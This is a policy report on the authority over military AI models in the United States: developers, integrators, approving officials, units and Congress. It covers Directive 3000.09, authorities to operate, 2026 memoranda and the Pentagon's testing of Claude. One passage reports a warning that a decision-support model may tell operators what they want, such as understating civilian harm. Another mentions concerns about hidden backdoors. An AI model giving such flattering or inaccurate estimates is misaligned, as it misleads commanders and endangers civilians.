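# Who should control and authorise military AI models: approval, use by units, and the developer's say

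## Who is involved and what there is to decide

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) models to sort intelligence, suggest targets and plan operations. Private companies train many of these models, and the most capable ones began as products for civilian customers. The company that trains a model does not command the soldiers who use it, and their officers had no part in the training and often cannot inspect the model. Several parties therefore share authority over the model, and people who disagree about who should "control" military AI may mean different parts of that authority. The best documented cases come from the United States, where the Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. This report uses "the Pentagon" for both names.

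### From drone video to language models

Project Maven was the Pentagon's first major effort to bring technology companies' AI into military operations. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created it on 26 April 2017 with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He gave the team the narrow first task of fielding software to take over part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team started with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reports a 2017 conference talk by the team's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor. He said the software would look for 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst would come to do the work of two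 or three. He did not expect AI to select targets in combat "any time soon", and he thought the government could assemble a working system only "with commercial partners alongside us".

Google became one of those partners in September 2017, on an 18-month contract. It worked through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had sought to conceal its role this way. After journalists revealed the work in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking management to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the contract would run out in March 2019 and that Google would not sign a follow-on, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google continued the work for the remaining nine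 months. At the time of her announcement, Greene's division was also pursuing a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract.

Maven continued after losing Google, its best-known supplier. In *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, the Washington think tank CSIS quotes a former Maven official who put the budget in late 2022 at $257 million a year and the number of people labelling data at 400. After the protests, Google had published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company removed that pledge in February 2025.

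Large language models, which will attempt almost any request a user can put into words, began to reach classified networks in 2024. That November Anthropic, the developer of the model Claude, announced with Palantir and Amazon Web Services that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on a cloud cleared for secret data. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, cites reports that Claude now forms part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. By May 2026 Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic had refused such terms and was fighting the consequences in court.

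A detector trained to recognise 38 classes of object cannot draft a strike plan, and its training settles most of what a unit can do with it. A language model can attempt many more tasks, so somebody has to decide which are acceptable. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses, which is a poor fit for a general-purpose model. A researcher at Google DeepMind similarly complained to Nolan that the company was supplying general models it had neither trained nor evaluated for surveillance or weapons.

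### The parties

The developer is the company or team that trains the model. The integrator is the contractor that builds the model into a military system. The integrator often holds the main contract, and the developer then deals with the armed force only through it. Palantir is an integrator of Claude, and ECS Federal had roughly that role for Google.

The approving authority is the official who permits an armed force to field a system or connect it to a network. Several officials may hold parts of this role. Certain autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Software on a military network needs an authority to operate, which is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running it there. Granting one means the official has judged the software safe enough to connect, but it doesn't establish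 that the software's answers are right.

The operational unit is the military formation whose staff use the model's outputs. Its commander is the officer who decides what the unit does, including whether it attacks.

The legislature funds military AI, can change the law that governs it, and can demand to know what happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists several reporting duties that Congress has written into recent defence acts. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes its directive on autonomy in weapons. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. These duties all concern weapons, so none of them applies to a model that only advises human staff.

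### A ranked list of sites

Suppose a company trains a model that analyses drone video and intercepted messages and ranks sites by how likely the enemy is to be using them for military purposes. An integrator installs the model on a classified network. Each morning a brigade's intelligence cell reads the ranking and draws on it for target nominations, which are proposals that a commander consider attacking a person, object or place. One morning the site ranked third of forty is a walled depot at the edge of a town. Trucks arrive there at night and the intercepted messages mention deliveries, but the depot could hold either artillery shells or flour.

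Real systems may do much more. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a use case in which the software also draws on satellite images and civilians' social media posts, gives a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for every entry, and then proposes aircraft and munitions for the target the analyst picks.

Three rules of the law of armed conflict govern any attack on the depot. They are set out most fully in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the rules in substance, while disagreeing over detail.

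- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may aim only at combatants (or civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting) and military objectives. A building counts as a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation would bring a definite military advantage at the time.
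- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions in attack: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm down, and must call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm looks excessive.

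The brigade's ranking bears mainly on distinction, and only on part of it. To be a military objective, the depot must have a military use and its destruction that day must offer a military advantage, but the ranking covers only military use. The ranking is also relative. Third place means that 37 sites look less military than the depot, but on a quiet day the evidence about all forty may still be weak. The list has no information about the families who sleep in the next street, so the staff must judge proportionality from other sources. Precautions may call for another drone flight over the depot in daylight, which somebody in the brigade has to think of and order.

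### Advice and weapons

The site-ranking model is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a military decision but does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This second definition follows the Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). States have not agreed on a common definition. The Pentagon also recognises a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and an operator-supervised weapon, which selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it.

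A small change to the example puts the same model in a different category. If the integrator sends the top-ranked site to an armed drone, which strikes without anyone choosing the site, the model is part of an autonomous weapon. If a soldier must first pick the depot from the list and the drone then finds its own way there, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The developer has not changed the model in either case and may not know which arrangement the force has chosen.

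Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a real example, the Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. The force therefore uses it as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it is capable of more autonomy. The force can reverse that choice without a new model or drone.

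The Department of Defense directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover the ranking as long as the brigade uses it only for advice. Yet the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes cueing potential targets to an operator and prioritising selected targets among the functions such a weapon may perform. When separate software does the same work, the directive does not apply. Rosen and Anderson-Samways regard this as a critical gap, because by the time a person decides, the software has already determined which options that person sees. The usual argument for the exclusion is that a human still reviews the list and decides whether to strike. This is true of the brigade, but it leaves open how much the human adds.

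President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline fell in early September, but officials were still reviewing the directive later that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an account of Washington Post reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

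### Seven powers

"Control" over the site-ranking model covers at least seven separate powers, and no party in the example holds them all.

| Power | What its holder decides | Who holds it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping the model's behaviour | What the model learns from, what it refuses, how it weighs night-time trucks against intercepted messages | The developer, and the integrator through its settings |
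| Setting contract terms | Which uses the parties allow on paper | The developer, the integrator and the Pentagon, by negotiation |
| Approving fielding | Whether the system may run on the network and enter operational use | The approving authority |
| Permitting a given task | Whether the cell may use the ranking for target nominations or only, say, to plan drone flights | The commander, within higher policy |
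| Acting on an output | Whether to nominate the depot, and whether to strike it | The intelligence cell, then the commander |
| Withdrawing the model | Whether and when use of the model stops | Several parties, each by different means |
| Investigating failures | What went wrong, and who gets to see the evidence | The armed force, with help from the companies; the legislature from outside |

Public assurances tend to cover only one row of this table. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that when Bloomberg asked about new targeting doctrine in June 2026, a Pentagon official answered that its AI "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". Taken at face value, the statement is about the power to act on an output. The brigade commander can be fully in charge of the strike on the depot and still have had no say in how the model treats night-time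 trucks, and no way to find out how it treats them.

A developer can also use one power in a way that undoes another. Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon includes a statement that the company's models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts who spoke to Nolan read this as a hope that the Pentagon has no duty to honour. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, added that the terms require Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful government use. If he is right, Google has agreed to contract terms that give away much of its power over the model's behaviour. A developer could also accept a contract with no restrictions and still deliver a model that declines certain requests.

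Approving a model for fielding and permitting its use for a particular task can just as easily be separate decisions. An official may allow the site-ranking model onto the network expecting analysts to use it to decide where to send drones. Some weeks later, the cell starts copying the top five sites into its target nominations. The software is the same and the authority to operate still stands, but an error now has far graver consequences. Someone in the brigade decided to use the model for targeting, perhaps without realising that this was a new decision.

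How a party can withdraw a model depends on where the model runs. In 2018 Google could decline to renew its contract, which took effect after nine months and did not bind the Pentagon's other suppliers. A developer that serves its model from its own computers could in principle cut off access within the hour, but one that has handed over a copy for a closed network may have no technical means of doing so. The commander can tell the cell to stop reading the list. The government can end the contract, and according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the June 2026 memorandum requires it to do so when an AI company wishes to limit how the government uses its products.

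Suppose, finally, that the brigade strikes the depot and it turns out to have held flour. An investigator would want the video and messages the model processed that night, the version of the model used, the ranking it produced, and the analyst's reasons for nominating the third site. The unit has some of this and the integrator's logs may have more, but only the developer knows how the model was trained, and the developer's engineers may lack the clearance to see the inputs. Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations observe that the same memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. This leaves Congress as the main check from outside the executive branch.

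Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, reported in October 2026 on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, a system that nobody monitors may leave few records for investigators. The Pentagon office that helps teach the responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

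## Approval before a model is fielded

Officials outside the brigade must approve the software before the brigade's intelligence cell can use its rankings. The Pentagon has four approval procedures for military AI, and a system may need all of them or only one or two, depending on what it does.

| Approval | Who signs | What they examine | What they leave unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a weapon | Lawyers for the service or agency acquiring it | Whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, above all the law of war | Whether a particular attack with it is lawful |
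| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Three senior Pentagon officials before development, and three before fielding | Whether an autonomous weapon allows enough human judgement and is safe enough, on the evidence of its design, tests and training | Weapons that only ever engage targets an operator has selected, and all software that is not part of a weapon |
| Authority to operate | An official responsible for the network's security | The security risk of running the software there | Whether the software's answers are right |
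| Testing and evaluation | The organisation that owns the system reports the results; for the largest programmes, the Pentagon's test director approves the plans | Whether the system works as intended in realistic conditions | Conditions the testers did not think of, and whether the use is lawful |

The site-ranking model needs testing and an authority to operate as long as the brigade uses it only for advice. If the integrator builds it into a weapon, it also needs the other two approvals.

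### Lawyers, network officials and testers

Countries that have ratified Additional Protocol I must determine, for every new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but its policy requires a similar review. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 makes the head of each service or agency responsible for a legal review before it acquires or modifies a weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. The lawyers assess the weapon in general and its intended use, so they might object to a drone that cannot tell a military truck from a civilian van, but they cannot determine in advance whether a particular strike would be proportionate.

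Security vetting can be extensive without testing a model's judgement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, also authorised Anthropic's model, Claude, for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. An official could grant either approval without checking whether Claude interprets an intercepted message correctly.

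The Pentagon has gone further for AI that helps write software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction in force since 8 September 2026. Teams that develop proprietary software may use only AI services that meet the department's AI cybersecurity guide and hold a formal cybersecurity approval. The supplier must promise by contract not to train outside models on government data. Teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any change to a safety-critical function.

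Testing comes closest to checking whether the brigade's ranking is any good. Developmental tests check a design while engineers are still working on it, and operational tests have ordinary users try the finished system under realistic conditions. For weapons that contain AI, Directive 3000.09 also requires testers to look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. It also requires them to test again after later changes, to make sure that critical safety features still work.

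The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". These need not be the lowest possible levels, and the directive gives no number for what is acceptable. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander did not mean to attack, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. The approving official can learn from a test report how often such errors occurred in trials, but still has to decide how many are acceptable.

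### The senior review, step by step

The senior review covers new autonomous weapons and existing weapons that a service converts to autonomous operation, even if they also have a semi-autonomous mode. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

The directive exempts four groups:

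- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, so long as they select only equipment as targets (a ship's automatic gun that shoots down missiles, for instance);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only equipment;
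- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The Congressional Research Service says the senior review also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts those with no autonomous mode. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary acquisition, testing and legal review.

A service that is unsure whether its weapon needs the review can ask a working group drawn from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff. If it does, the service sends a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. Three officials must approve before formal development begins: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Formal development begins roughly when early design work ends and the service commits to building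 the weapon.

At this stage the three officials judge a design and a set of plans. They verify that the design would let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon would finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or ask an operator for more input. The officials check how the design and the plan for using it account for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also check the safeguards against failure and tampering, the test plans, and the plans for following the department's AI principles. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

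The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the research under secretary as one of the approving officials. The officials now need evidence that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour. Operators must have adequate training and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Somebody must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs or the use that could cause failures, and the full legal review must be complete. "Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, so a weapon that soldiers try out in an exercise or experiment does not count as fielded.

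In cases of "urgent military need", any of these four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for the waiver or require a review afterwards. The waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. Other parts of the directive separately require the services to test a weapon and have lawyers review it, and on a literal reading a waiver leaves those duties in place.

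Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the waiver when it reissued the directive that year. Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver. The committees can then question the decision, but the deputy secretary does not need their consent.

### Why the directive does not require a "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" appears in neither the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons nor the version it replaced, although many people believe the policy requires one, meaning a person who selects every target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out about the earlier version. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular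 weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive requires human judgement over the use of force, but that judgement can come much earlier than the choice of a target. For example, a commander with good evidence that enemy howitzers are hidden in a forest, and that no civilians remain there, might launch a drone to search the forest for one hour and destroy any howitzer it finds. She has decided where, when and why to use force, and against what kind of object, although no person picks out the individual howitzer.

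The drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive because a type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group that an operator has selected. The Pentagon may still field it if the officials approve. The directive requires "appropriate" levels of human judgement, which the Congressional Research Service explains does not mean manual control of the weapon. A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the setting.

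The belief that a human in the loop is mandatory may come from the directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. A programme that keeps an operator selecting each target avoids the need for six signatures from four very senior people, which is a strong reason to design a weapon that way. But the Pentagon can still decide that autonomy justifies seeking those signatures, so the directive does not guarantee a developer that a person will choose every target.

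### How the Pentagon tested new versions of Claude

The senior review does not cover a language model that only advises analysts, but Anthropic's lawsuit against the government produced a record of how the Pentagon tested one. Anthropic was challenging, among other things, its designation as a supply chain risk, a legal finding that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from defence systems. To justify the designation, the Pentagon had warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors, or might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. In its order of 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore had to consider how the model reached military systems and who checked it.

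Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The deployed copy does not change by itself, and Anthropic's engineers cannot patch it as they would ordinary software. They have to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. Before anyone approves each new model for operational use, outside cloud providers and the Pentagon carry out security tests and their own evaluations. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluation and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

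This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the Pentagon could check its product. But the government offered no evidence against the account, and the court noted that the government never explained in its record why such testing would miss drift or hidden biases. The account is therefore fairly reliable on who runs the tests. It is less informative about how demanding they are, because the court's summary doesn't include a pass mark or the number of prompts.

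Evaluators who compare prompts with answers can find only the faults their prompts bring out. If nobody writes a test case about a bakery's depot that receives flour at night, the model may pass and still rank the depot third. The model may also behave differently when the brigade uses it with the integrator's settings and live military data than it does alone.

Excluding the developer makes the evaluation more independent, but it also excludes the people who know most about how the model was trained. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in January 2026 that the limits his company wanted came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company did not consider Claude safe for lethal autonomous warfare, based on its own training and testing. The procedure in the court record gives such a judgement no formal weight, so the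 Pentagon can ask for the developer's view and then approve the model anyway.

### The January 2026 memorandum

While those negotiations were under way, the Pentagon set out to speed up its approvals. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including testing, certification and authorities to operate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed it, told them to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". Besides calling for any-lawful-use terms in AI contracts, the memorandum changed approvals in three main ways.

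The memorandum requires the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion in future purchases. For a model like Claude, the security tests, the evaluation and the replacement of the old version would all have to fit into those 30 days, unless the developer hands over a copy before release. The deadline gives officials a reason to choose tests they can finish in time, although the memorandum does not tell them to approve a model that fails its tests.

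It also called for rapid reciprocity between authorities to operate, meaning that officials responsible for one network accept the security approval that another network's officials have already given. Reciprocity saves much repeated work if the two networks and their uses are alike, but the officials who accept the approval are relying on someone else's judgement about a different setting.

The largest change was the Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth directed the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up. The board meets monthly and has authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", which are rules made by the department rather than Congress. The memorandum gives no criteria for a waiver and no expiry date, and it does not require the board to publish its decisions. The under secretary, Emil Michael, is also one of the three officials who must sign off on an autonomous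 weapon before development.

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive the senior review. But the memorandum does not mention the directive, which reserves the waiver for the deputy secretary, so the board may not have this power. The uncertainty matters for Congress because the reporting duty in section 1061, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, covers waivers issued under the directive. If the board waived a review under the memorandum instead, the Pentagon might argue that it did not have to report the waiver.

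### The case for speed and the case against waivers

The argument for fast approval is that models improve quickly. If a new model spends a year in approval, it is out of date by the time soldiers receive it, while an enemy with fewer procedures may already have a newer one. Delay can therefore lead to deaths, which a reviewer will miss if they consider only the harm the system might do. Hegseth concluded in the January memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

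This reasoning is most convincing for defence against drones, because a base may come under attack while it waits for approval. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes the Pentagon's approval of counter-drone weapons as historically lengthy. Hegseth signed the original guidance on 28 September 2026. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials will also issue interim or time-limited approvals, but only where testing indicates low or manageable risk.

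Most of these measures cut repetition and waiting but keep the tests. Faster approval can also make a force safer, because a unit keeps using the worse model while it waits for a better one to be approved. For the same reason, Directive 3000.09 requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly.

A waiver, by contrast, can remove the check altogether. If the board waives the evaluation of the site-ranking model, the authority to operate remains, and the brigade may end up with secure software that gives bad advice. A fault in a shared model can affect every list it produces, whereas a careless analyst spoils only one brigade's list. The January memorandum is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. Under it, officials must track the speed of deployment, use of the systems and their effect on missions, but none of the named measures counts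 errors or harm to civilians.

Supporters of fast fielding can answer that users will find the faults. The memorandum calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback "within days not years" and frequent updates. This works well for software that drafts supply orders, since someone notices when the wrong parts arrive. It works much less well for targeting, because if the brigade destroys the depot from the air, it may never learn what was inside.

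Fast approval therefore depends on good monitoring afterwards, and there is little evidence that the monitoring is good. Besides the gaps in monitoring that the Government Accountability Office found, six of the ten officials it surveyed said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that those tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The survey gives little reason to think that monitoring would make up for a test the board had waived, although it was small and a team that has identified risks may be doing its job well.

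The two sides disagree more about which systems should be approved quickly than about quick approval itself. Shared test results and interim approvals make sense for a weapon that shoots at incoming drones, because waiting is dangerous and the targets are machines. If a model that feeds target nominations isn't fielded this month, analysts can usually carry on as before, and a mistake in using it can kill people next to a depot. The case for urgency, and therefore for a waiver, is much weaker for such a model.

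### What NSPM-11 ordered

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, replaced the previous administration's National Security Memorandum 25. The text published by the White House orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but gives no guidance on what an official should do when testing takes longer than the schedule allows. It does not mention the Barrier Removal Board or its waivers.

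The update of Directive 3000.09 was due by 3 September, together with a classified annex and a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The director of national intelligence and the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, had to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security by 3 October. These methods could matter more than the directive for the site-ranking model, because the order for them is not limited to weapons.

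The memorandum's order to end contracts applies only to AI companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, so it does not cover every company that wants to limit the government's use of its products. Agency heads may also grant exceptions of up to a year. One of the memorandum's policies is that no company should be able to "prevent use of" an AI system that the forces depend on. It is debatable whether a usage restriction in a contract does that.

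The privacy group EPIC objected to the memorandum as a whole. It wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum does say that the use of AI must always be consistent with those rights. But it also states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a person who believes an agency has ignored it cannot sue under the memorandum alone.

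No revision of Directive 3000.09 appears to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have issued one without publicity, so the January 2023 rules described here could already be out of date. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, thought the order to revise the directive could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons, but NSPM-11 gives little indication of what would change. The revised directive must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policies, and the Pentagon must review it every year. The memorandum does not specify whether the six signatures, the four exemptions or the deputy secretary's waiver should remain. The Pentagon must report any change to the defence committees, so Congress may learn of it before the public does.

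## Decision aids, updated models and tools adopted by units

Before officials can apply any of these procedures, someone has to classify the system as a weapon or a staff aid, as a new system or a new version of an old one, and as an official programme or a tool a unit adopted on its own. The classification determines who must approve the system and what evidence they see, and in some cases it means that no approval is required.

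### A model that only recommends targets

The brigade's site-ranking model needs none of the six signatures that an autonomous weapon would, because an analyst still selects the target. Directive 3000.09 does not specify how long the analyst must spend reviewing the ranking or what they must check, so the system remains exempt even if the analyst accepts the ranking in ten seconds.

The argument for a separate approval rests on a comparison with autonomous weapons, which are reviewed largely because a software fault can determine what a force attacks. A decision aid can have nearly the same effect. If it ranks forty sites and the staff have time to examine only five, the ranking has excluded the other thirty-five before anyone looks. The staff may not be able to check the five they do examine properly either, because the software has merged video and messages into a single ranking and the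 commander wants an answer within the hour. On this view, a model with so much influence over targets needs an approval designed for that influence, beyond a security sign-off and general testing.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example in which time pressure makes checking harder. The target is about to move, so the analyst asks for new strike options that use only nearby aircraft. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh the extra harm against the chance that the target escapes. They make the decision but rely on the software's estimate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model may produce the answers its operators want, for instance by understating civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. They say such faults have appeared in experiments with advanced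 models and could plausibly affect military systems, which is weaker evidence than a documented failure in the field.

The usual argument for exempting decision aids from senior approval is that a human still decides. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made a version of this argument to a panel that advises the UK Ministry of Defence. According to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), he said that false information from a decision aid causes harm only if a person both believes it and acts on it. An autonomous weapon has no such person after activation, which is a reason to examine it more strictly. Defenders of the exemption can add that maps, informants' reports and spreadsheets also shape what a commander considers. If influence over targeting were enough to require senior approval, most intelligence software would need it.

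This is a good objection to putting every decision aid through the full weapons review, but it is less convincing against a lighter approval. Blanchard did not conclude that decision aids are safe. He argued that efforts to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. An approving official could check this by asking whether the analyst can open the video and messages behind the depot's third-place ranking, and whether the cell has time to do so on a normal morning. If the analyst can't open them or the cell lacks the time, the human decision offers much less protection than the objection assumes.

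The reply also works better for some errors than others. An analyst can reject a depot that the model wrongly ranks third, but may never look at a rocket battery that it wrongly ranks thirty-eighth, and that battery could then fire on the brigade's own soldiers.

Members of the British panel also warned that AI used well before the targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it. Suppose the brigade uses the ranking only to plan drone flights. The depot ranks high, so drones watch it every night and record more trucks, while nobody watches a similar building across town that ranks low. When the staff later choose targets without the model, most of their evidence is about places the model ranked high. An approval that applies only to "targeting" software would not cover this use, but one that applies to everything that feeds into targeting could cover much of the headquarters' work.

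Decision aids already get some scrutiny, as the Pentagon's evaluations of Claude show. But the current rules do not require a senior official to decide that a model is good enough for target nominations in particular. Such a requirement would be less burdensome than the weapons review, and the case for it is strongest where staff cannot easily check the output themselves.

### When a changed model becomes a new system

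The Navy hunts mines with uncrewed underwater vehicles that use computer vision. When it moved some of them to different waters, they began to report mines that were not there. Beck and Plumb (2025), in *DIU and CDAO*, attribute the false alarms to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. They were then running the two Pentagon technology offices named in the title, both of which worked on the solution.

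The usual remedy is to add images from the new waters, retrain the model, test it again and send out the update. The Pentagon's separate networks slowed this process because staff had to fly hard drives from place to place, and an update took six months. The two offices and the Navy brought in commercial tools for building and deploying models, which helped cut the time to a few days in an exercise.

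Beck and Plumb do not give the rate of false alarms before or after the change, or the number of real mines the vehicles missed. An approving official would need both figures, because engineers can reduce false alarms by raising a model's threshold for reporting a mine, but the model will then miss more mines. Beck and Plumb also do not say whether anyone approved the retrained model again. An official had time to examine each version when an update took six months, but with an update every few days, either the examination must be very quick or one approval must cover many versions.

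The Navy's vehicles first ran an unchanged model in new waters, then a changed model in the same waters. An approval procedure could treat these two changes quite differently. An authority to operate, which is a security approval, is affected mainly by changes in software. CSIS explains that an unplanned modification can put the authority at risk and force a programme to restart a process that often takes 6 to 18 months. Programme offices therefore have a reason to avoid changing their software even when a change would improve it. Moving a model to a new region changes no software, so the approval could remain valid even if the model performs worse there. A former official who supported Maven told CSIS that its data suited desert under a clear sky and high sun, and that performance dropped in a snowy landscape.

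The Pentagon partly addresses this problem with a "continuous" authority to operate, for which it issued guidance in February 2022. Officials approve the conditions under which a team develops updates, along with automated tests and an internal review that every update must pass, rather than approving each version separately. The authority does not expire as long as the system's security stays at the required level. This makes frequent retraining practical, but the process cannot confirm that the model still recognises mines unless the tests include good images from the waters where the Navy now uses it.

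British policy has a better trigger for re-examining a model. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, requires teams to define the environment in which a model has performed acceptably and then monitor whether the system is still operating within it. Moving to new waters would immediately raise the question of approval, even if nobody had changed the model. After retraining, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new, since a model can lose earlier abilities. The Navy would have to test its updated model on images from both places. Beck and Plumb likewise expect suppliers to deliver test data with their models so that engineers can look for such losses.

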